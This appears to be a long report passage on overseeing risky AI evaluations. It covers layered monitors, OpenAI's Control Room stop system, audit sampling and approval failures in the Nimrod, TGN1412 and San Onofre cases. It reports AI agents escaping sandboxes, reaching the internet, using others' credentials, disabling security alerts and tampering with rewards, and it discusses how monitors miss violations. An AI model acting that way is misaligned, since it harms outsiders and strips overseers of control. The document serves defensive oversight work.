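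OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how this monitoring works in stages. Simple classifiers first screen the model's internal activity. If they flag something, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then reconstruct the events and look up the purpose of the evaluation. Most activity never reaches the later, more expensive stages.

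OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers (producing the model's output). The share varies substantially between workloads, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of its total computing it monitors. At 20%, a campaign that used $10,000 of inference would need another $2,000 for monitoring. The $50,000 review in the earlier example would cost more than monitoring for any campaign that used less than $250,000 of inference. Monitoring also doesn't delay the start of an evaluation.

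Staging can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and real violations are as rare as in Anthropic's search, about one in 23,500 runs. Staff would receive about 235 false alarms for every real one, and would probably start to dismiss alarms. If a second stage cleared nine in ten of the false alarms without losing any real ones, about 24 false alarms would remain for every real one.

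Alerts also need a route that the agent can't alter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering the monitor's notifications too.

### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

Stop authority is the power to end a run immediately, held by a named person or an automatic monitor. The person should not need permission from the team that wants the results. Stopping a harmless run usually costs little. If it wastes $500 of computing time, and letting a real violation continue would do $1 million of harm, stopping is worthwhile whenever an alert has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. People on call may want far more certainty than that before they interrupt a colleague's work.

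Since August, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. Its system pages these teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. A separate target is for the monitoring system to issue the alert within 30 minutes of surfacing the activity. OpenAI's September guidelines for training propose alerts that automatically pause the affected run as well as calling someone, according to The Indian Express.

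In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, including evaluations. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier to every request for output from a model.
3. Before answering, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job is still authorised.
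4. If a person or a monitor has told Control Room to stop the job, it refuses permission and the model produces nothing more.

OpenAI says a model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay. If Control Room fails, every request is refused until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule first applied to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days. The rule is safer than letting jobs continue unsupervised, but a fault in one service can halt all the research that depends on it.

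The controls are part of the software that runs the models, so they work even if a researcher's own code has no way to shut itself down. That code can keep running after the model stops, and so can any program the agent may have started in the sandbox. A laboratory with a similar system should therefore also shut down the sandbox and its network connections.

Control Room also includes a form of prior approval. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. This is closer to a rule for evaluations than anything in the company's training guidelines or frameworks. Press accounts of the announcement don't make clear whether jobs can share a safety case. If many can share one, the requirement works much like a standing protocol. If each job needs its own, the approvers face the workload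 problem described earlier. Either way, a laboratory could use the same mechanism to enforce a protocol's expiry date, by refusing output to any job whose approval has lapsed.

The 35 seconds are only a small part of the response time when people decide whether to stop the model. If OpenAI only just meets both 30-minute targets, the model stops a little over an hour after its activity first appears in the monitoring system. Eliminating the final 35-second step would shorten that time by about 1%. Those 35 seconds would matter much more if the monitor triggered the stop automatically.

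Actual responses can be faster than the targets. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. A laboratory that replaces prior approval with monitoring therefore still has delays, but they are less predictable and affect many tests at once.

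These times and costs are the companies' own figures. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published an independent test of Control Room, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. No agreed standard exists to compare the companies' figures with. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes developing good practice with the industry, which could later inform formal standards, but AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements.

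A laboratory must also decide whether an alert stops one run or the whole campaign. At the rate in AISI's exercise, a campaign of 200 runs would have about 16 incidents. If a monitor catches 90% of them in time and each alert stops only that run, the chance that at least one incident gets through is about 81%. If the runs are sequential and the first alert stops the campaign, the chance falls to about 10%. Parallel runs would reduce this advantage, but one identifier for the whole campaign would let a single instruction stop them all.

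### Auditing a sample of finished runs

Auditors look for violations that the monitor missed. Reading every transcript takes a long time, so laboratories often check a sample. Before the incidents of 2026 came to light, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Suppose auditors choose 300 runs at random and find no violations. If 1% of all runs broke the limits, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be

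$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean runs is 3/n, so 100 clean runs put it at about 3% and 3,000 at about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every violation they read. If they notice only 80% of violations, the upper limit after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The runs must also come from the kind of test that the auditors want to judge. If 100 of the 300 runs used the newest model and the rest used older ones, the upper limit for the newest model is 3%.

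The same rule limits what a break-out test can prove. If a model fails to escape in 50 attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 6%. The risk in an ordinary run is probably lower, because the model has a different task, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

Auditors can also ask how likely they are to miss violations that have already happened. Suppose 20 runs in a large campaign broke the limits and auditors read a random 5% of all runs. Each violating run has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the auditors see none of them is

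$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. Larger samples help, but a single violation remains hard to find:

| Violating runs | None seen if 5% audited | None seen if 20% audited | None seen if 50% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 60 | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

OpenAI also uses a 5% sample, but within its monitoring system. According to NDTV Profit, it takes a random 5% of the activity that its first screen cleared and sends it to the next stage, to find behaviour the screen missed. If the screen missed 20 separate pieces of misconduct, this sample too would have a 36% chance of containing none of them.

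Random audits work well for common faults but will probably miss rare, severe events unless the sample is very large. If the launch script leaves the scope out of one prompt in ten, a sample of 30 runs has a 96% chance of including at least one such prompt. But Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, and a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, auditors would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the runs.

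A clean audit can therefore be accurate and still give little reassurance. If the true violation rate is just under 1%, a campaign of 200 runs would have about two violations on average. That may be acceptable if a violation is a run lasting ten minutes too long, but not if it is an attack on a hospital. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, auditors would need about 300,000 clean runs, and the model would probably be out of date before they had them.

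A laboratory can search for rare failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. OpenAI gives AI agents considerable computing power to vary a model's tasks and environment in search of misbehaviour. It reports that this method has found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary runs.

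An audit should cover both runs chosen for warning signs and runs picked at random. Auditors can read every run that a monitor stopped, every run with a refused connection in the network log, and every run in which the model gave up on its assigned target. A separate random sample lets them estimate how many violations occur without these signs. They should calculate the violation rate from the random sample alone, because runs chosen for warning signs will contain more violations than usual.

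Automated review of every transcript can cover more, but its results depend on what the reviewing system can detect. Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident that a later search found. All such reviews need reliable records, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing them so that nobody can alter them later. Staff should also compare the transcripts with network logs collected outside the sandbox, since a transcript may not record everything a program did.

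### When checks can replace prior approval

Checks can replace prior approval if they can stop a violation before it does serious harm. To judge this, a laboratory needs to compare how long it takes to stop a run after the first forbidden action with how quickly that action could cause irreversible damage.

After its July incident, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox, which according to Business Today was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. With an alert that early, staff could have discussed it for an hour and still stopped the agents before the breach. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, using an incident it had already studied, so the result doesn't show how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

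An agent with live internet access can do harm within seconds by sending a message, publishing code or spending money before the monitor has finished reading the transcript. In AISI's exercise, agents had acted against outsiders before staff ended the runs, and even stopping a run within 35 seconds would not have recalled a message already sent.

Monitors that block an action before it takes effect avoid this problem. Anthropic has built one for its own evaluations. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor suits a sealed sandbox, where any outside connection is a violation. If the test allows internet access, the monitor has to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones, which is harder. Anthropic calls these measures preliminary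 and does not report how many attempts the monitor misses.

The earlier cost comparison can include the effect of monitoring. If s is the share of incidents that the checks stop before they do harm, individual review is worth its delay when

$$q \times (1-s) \times d \times H > C$$

As before, q is the chance of an incident, d the share that a review would prevent, H the harm and C the cost. In the example based on AISI's incident rate, the harm needed to justify a review was about $100,000. If the first alert stops the campaign, that threshold rises to about $1 million when the checks work 90% of the time, and to about $200,000 when they work half the time. The equation treats failures of review and of monitoring as independent. If both rely on the same mistaken belief about the sandbox, the checks will often fail in the same cases that reviewers would have missed.

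For a familiar test in a sealed sandbox, a laboratory can estimate s by triggering harmless violations and timing the response. If the monitor reliably blocks them, it is reasonable to start the run under a standing protocol. For an attack exercise on the live internet, s is likely to be lower and H higher, so the exercise should have individual review as well as every check described here. Audits don't raise s for the runs they examine, because those runs have already finished, but they help the laboratory decide whether to renew the protocol.

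Before a hazardous test starts, someone has to decide whether it is worth running and whether its result would justify the risk to people who never agreed to take part. Monitoring can't replace those decisions, however quickly the laboratory can stop the run.

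## How approval systems fail and how to notice

An approval system can delay tests without making them safer, and it can let a dangerous test through. A laboratory can have both problems at once, since a long review isn't necessarily a careful one. The best evidence of how this happens comes from investigations of an aircraft, a drug trial and a nuclear plant, which established what the approvers had known and what they had missed.

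### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot duct, most likely after an overflow during mid-air refuelling. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the wider causes for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case the best opportunity to find design flaws introduced between 1969 and 1989. He believes a competent one would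 have prevented the accident.

In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had completed the task. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Part of the same ducting had burst in a Nimrod in November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished.

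In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An evaluator who has run the same test suite 50 times without trouble could easily assume it is safe for the same reason.

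An ordinary audit might not have caught any of this. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, and seldom whether the argument was right. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard the same complaint. If an AI laboratory checks only that each submission includes a completed form, a dissent and three signatures, it could approve something as poor as the Nimrod's safety case.

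Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that their authors wouldn't start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues say the ministry has since considered risk cases and rejected them. They also warn that safety cases for AI could become paper safety, partly because developers tend to write them once a model is finished, to justify releasing it. Evaluators can avoid that problem by writing the case for a test while they can still change the sandbox.

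A laboratory could list unresolved hazards at the top of every submission, name the person who must deal with each, and refuse approval while any serious hazard remains unresolved. It could also occasionally ask an approver, without warning, to name the worst hazard in a test they have just approved and the evidence that it is under control. An approver who can't answer has probably not read the submission. It is also worth asking the person who launches the runs the same question.

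### An approved drug trial that made six men critically ill

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The UK's medicines regulator and a local ethics committee had both approved the trial. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who treated the volunteers, describes what happened. Staff started a new infusion every ten minutes, giving six men the drug and two a placebo. Headaches were among the first symptoms and typically began an hour after a dose. An hour after the first dose, staff would already have been starting the seventh of the eight infusions. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill with lung injury and kidney failure, though all of them survived.

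Animal studies had found no detectable toxic effects. The regulator later said that the drug's activity in humans "was not predicted from apparently adequate pre-clinical testing", as quoted in PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. Independent critics disagreed, arguing that the early research was incomplete and that regulators had not seen all of it. Even if nobody could have predicted the reaction, a reviewer could have seen that dosing the men ten minutes apart left no time to notice a reaction. Under the plan, blood samples also went to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusions, so the results were unavailable as the men's condition worsened.

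The government set up an expert group to review trials of this kind. Its interim report recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for a reaction before giving any more, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The final report also called for outside expert advice on higher-risk drugs and a broader approach to calculating doses, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The group endorsed one approach that bases the starting dose on the smallest amount expected to have any biological effect in people. The recommendations cover first trials in humans, not all early-stage trials, Applied Clinical Trials reports, so most trials avoid the extra delay.

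AI evaluators can stage a campaign of 200 runs in the same way, by launching one, reading its record, launching ten more, and starting the rest only if those look normal. This works less well for AI than for drugs, because all six men who received TGN1412 reacted to it, while problems usually appear in only a small share of AI runs. At the incident rate in AISI's exercise, a single run would have about an 8% chance of revealing a problem, and ten runs about 57%. At the rate in Anthropic's search, the chance with ten runs would be only 0.04%. A staged start is therefore most useful against faults that affect nearly every run, such as a broken prompt.

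The pause between stages also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice harm. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its July breakout, so its evaluators would not have detected it during a one-day pause.

### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison, which ran the San Onofre nuclear plant, replaced the steam generators in two reactors in 2010 and 2011. Steam generators are large heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to make steam. The company concluded that 50.59, the rule that lets operators make some changes without prior approval, covered the replacement itself. It asked for licence amendments only for related changes to the plant's technical specifications.

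On January 31, 2012, a tube in one of San Onofre's new steam generators leaked, and staff shut the reactor down. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) gives an estimated public dose of 0.00005 millirem, or one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes in that reactor's generators had worn against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The company, which had expected the generator replacement project to cost about $680 million, closed both reactors permanently in 2013.

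In 2009, NRC inspectors picked the company's steam generator file as one of 35 items to examine and found nothing wrong with it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) concluded that the inspectors had missed an opportunity. Experts who reread the file after the plant closed found that the evidence did not fully support some of its conclusions. The company had also changed at least 14 calculation methods without mentioning them when it screened the project.

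American operators average about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year. If San Onofre was typical, its operator completed nearly 2,900 screenings and evaluations for its two reactors in the three years between inspections of this kind, and the inspectors looked at only about 1% of them. Their sample included the file that mattered, so reading the sampled files more closely would have helped more than taking a larger sample.

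NRC officials disagreed about whether the company should have asked for approval. One former regional manager thought it should have, and said the agency would not have approved the design. The leader of the team that inspected the plant after the leak thought no amendment was necessary, and the acting head of reactor regulation said he couldn't tell from the records. Using 50.59 was normal practice: 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them that way, and only six had obtained an amendment.

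Dapas and colleagues defend the rule, arguing that the company had not recognised its design error, so the error could not have appeared in its 50.59 evaluation. They also point out that the evaluation is meant to decide whether a change needs approval, and that a separate regulation requires the operator to verify the design. The NRC found that the company had violated that regulation. This is a strong defence of the rule's wording, but a licence review might still have found the error if the reviewers had questioned the design more closely than the company did.

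San Onofre is therefore weaker evidence against shortcuts than people sometimes suggest. It better supports the point that a correctly classified change can still be unsafe, which is why tests under a standing protocol still need separate checks of the sandbox. The word "replacement" can also mislead. San Onofre's new generators were as tall as the old ones but had 377 more tubes and weighed nearly 24 tons more.

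### Valid warnings that reviewers dismissed

Even reviewers who read a warning can wrongly decide that it doesn't matter. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some valid automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company doesn't say how many warnings the reviewers dismissed or how busy they were. Plausible causes include the overload that led to its April freeze and frequent false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and expects to make its detection more precise, which suggests it sees problems with both the reviewers' decisions and the monitors.

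Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, to see what flawed environments can do. In simulations, this model was prone to breaking out of its sandbox and attacking other systems, and it would tamper with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment shows that these warnings concerned flaws that can lead to dangerous behavior, not just untidy code. It doesn't show how much harm a few wrongly dismissed warnings would cause, because the model was trained on an unusually concentrated set of bad environments.

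Waiting times would not reveal careless decisions. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours in a week and receive 12 submissions that should each take four hours. They can avoid a backlog by spending three hours and 20 minutes on each one, and the change would show only in the time spent per review.

A laboratory can measure the quality of decisions directly by adding submissions with deliberate faults to the real ones, after telling reviewers that it sometimes does this. Whoever runs the exercise must be able to block the faulty evaluations from starting. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. This rate is also a rough estimate of d, the share of incidents that a review would prevent, but it will be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones.

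Reviewing twenty such submissions a year, at four hours each, would take less than 4% of the two reviewers' time. A second person could also reread a random sample of dismissed warnings, which takes less time and uses real cases.

### Splitting a test to stay under a limit

Any limit gives evaluators a reason to stay just below it. The sample protocol for offline cyber tests allows 500 runs per campaign, so someone who wants 2,000 runs could file four campaigns of 500. If each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of an incident, one campaign would have about a 5% chance of at least one incident, and four would have about an 18% chance. The reviewers accepted the 5% risk when they wrote the protocol but were not asked about the 18% risk.

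An evaluator can also split a test into two, each with only one of the original hazards. In the first, a model with its filters off might write attack code in a sealed sandbox. In the second, an agent with normal filters and internet access might receive that code as a file. Each test could look acceptable on its own, but together they combine reduced safeguards with a route to outside systems. Evaluators should therefore state on the form whether a test uses another test's output, and reviewers should judge linked tests as one.

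Evaluators may plan many campaigns just below a limit without trying to evade it. An evaluator who cuts a campaign from 600 runs to 500 has done what the limit was meant to encourage. A more suspicious pattern is several campaigns that share a model, an environment and a purpose and arrive within a few weeks of one another. Applying the limit to their combined total removes the advantage of splitting a large campaign into smaller ones. Evaluators should still be free to run a test in stages, as long as the reviewers have seen the whole plan.

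### Widening limits and expired protocols

Limits can also widen gradually. Suppose reviewers raise the eight-hour limit on a run by 10%, which seems minor, and later raise it by another 10%. After seven such increases, a run could last more than 15 hours. Reviewers would probably have refused such a large change in one step.

The San Onofre case exposed a similar weakness in the industry's guide to 50.59. Readers could take one sentence as allowing them to compare a new calculation method with its previous revision instead of with the method in the plant's safety report. Dapas and colleagues call the sentence potentially misleading, though they don't think it caused the faults at San Onofre. If each revision is compared only with the previous one, the method could move far from the approved version without any single change looking large. A standing protocol should therefore show each original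 limit beside the current one. It could also require a full review once the total change from the original exceeds, say, 25%.

People can also get used to faults. According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod fleet's fuel leaks did not cause concern in the 1970s and 1980s. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be a sandbox alert that staff have learned to ignore because it goes off in every run. The owner should either fix the cause or explain in the protocol why it is harmless.

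Safety documents can also go out of date. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports that San Onofre's safety file did not reflect many of the changes made to its steam generators over 25 years. NRC staff were supposed to review plants' updates to these files within 90 days. In a sample of 21 updates, they met the deadline for five and took more than a year for nine. Two of the managers responsible for the reviews called them a low priority. Neither had looked at the changes made under 50.59 as part of the reviews, and one thought another group was doing so.

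A launch script can block runs under an expired protocol, but people may extend the expiry date to get around it. An extension should require new evidence, such as a break-out attempt by the strongest model the protocol covers. Evaluators may also use an old copy of the script that lacks the check. To find runs launched that way, the laboratory can compare its computing records with its list of approvals.

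### Tests that nobody runs

If evaluators expect approval to take three weeks, they may avoid submitting a test. They might instead run a weaker version without tools, describe the work as debugging, or give it to a contractor with looser rules. The developer then knows less about the model, but the approval figures may improve because reviewers receive fewer difficult submissions.

A laboratory can look for missing tests by asking evaluators, before each new model arrives, which tests they would run if approval took no time. After the release, someone outside the review team can compare this list with the tests the evaluators ran and ask why any are missing. Approval won't always be the reason, because evaluators also drop tests when a task is broken or an earlier result has already answered the question.

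The incentive to skip a test is weaker if the model can't be released without the result, because skipping the test only postpones the release. But reviewers then come under more pressure to approve the test, so the person who sets the release date should not be able to overrule them.

### Warning signs and what to change

The table lists signs a laboratory can track, starting with those that are easiest to measure.

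| Warning sign | How to measure it | What to alter |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest submission keeps getting older | Each week, count the days since the evaluators first asked for approval, and note who has to act next | Add review hours or write a protocol for the commonest type of test if reviewers are the cause; fix the form or add engineers if repairs are |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything without change | Calculate the share for each type of test every quarter, with the hours spent per review, and plant some faults | Move the type to a standing protocol if reviewers catch the faults and real submissions are sound; reduce reviewers' workload or bring in other specialists if they miss them |
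| Evaluators claim more runs as routine | Divide the runs launched under protocols by all runs in the computing records | Check a sample of the declarations, and tighten any limit that people interpret too generously |
| Audits find deviations | Count deviations per 100 randomly chosen runs, by protocol and severity | Add an automatic check for the limit concerned; suspend the protocol if outsiders could have come to harm |
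| Evaluators cancel tests for lack of approval | Compare the tests they wanted with the tests they ran, and ask for reasons | Reserve review time for those tests, or make their results a condition of release |
| Reviewers dismiss valid warnings | Have a second person reread a random sample of dismissals | Tighten the criteria for dismissal and reduce false alarms |
| Campaigns cluster just below a limit | Add up campaigns that share a model, an environment and a purpose | Apply the limit to the total |
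| Runs continue under expired protocols | Compare launch dates with expiry dates, and count extensions made without new evidence | Block the launch route, and require a new break-out attempt for each extension |

Some of these signs will appear by chance. In the earlier example with standing protocols, 2.4 submissions a week went to individual review. Even when reviewers keep up comfortably, about five submissions a year would take more than two weeks and one would take more than three. An alarm set at two weeks would go off too often to mean much. The share approved without change is also noisy, because there are only about 31 submissions a quarter. A rise from 60% to 75% means about five more submissions approved without change, which could easily happen by chance.

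A high approval rate may mean that evaluators have learned to write good submissions, or that reviewers have stopped reading them. The laboratory should replace the review with a lighter check if waits are long, reviewers catch the faults planted to test them, and real submissions rarely contain faults. In that case, the review is delaying tests without protecting anyone. If reviewers miss the planted faults, short waits don't show that the system is working well.

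The share of runs claimed as routine needs particular attention because an increase looks like success. In the same example, a rise from 80% to 90% halves the reviewers' workload, so neither they nor the evaluators have reason to complain. The increase is harmless if the laboratory has added a protocol or extended one after a proper review. Otherwise, evaluators may be classifying harder tests as routine.

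Managers can also distort these figures by setting targets for them. If reviewers are told to reduce the age of the oldest submission, they can return it with a trivial question and count its age from zero when it comes back. Measuring age from the evaluators' first request prevents this. Someone who neither runs tests nor reviews them should collect the figures. That person should also have access to the computing records, because undeclared runs won't appear in the approval system's statistics.
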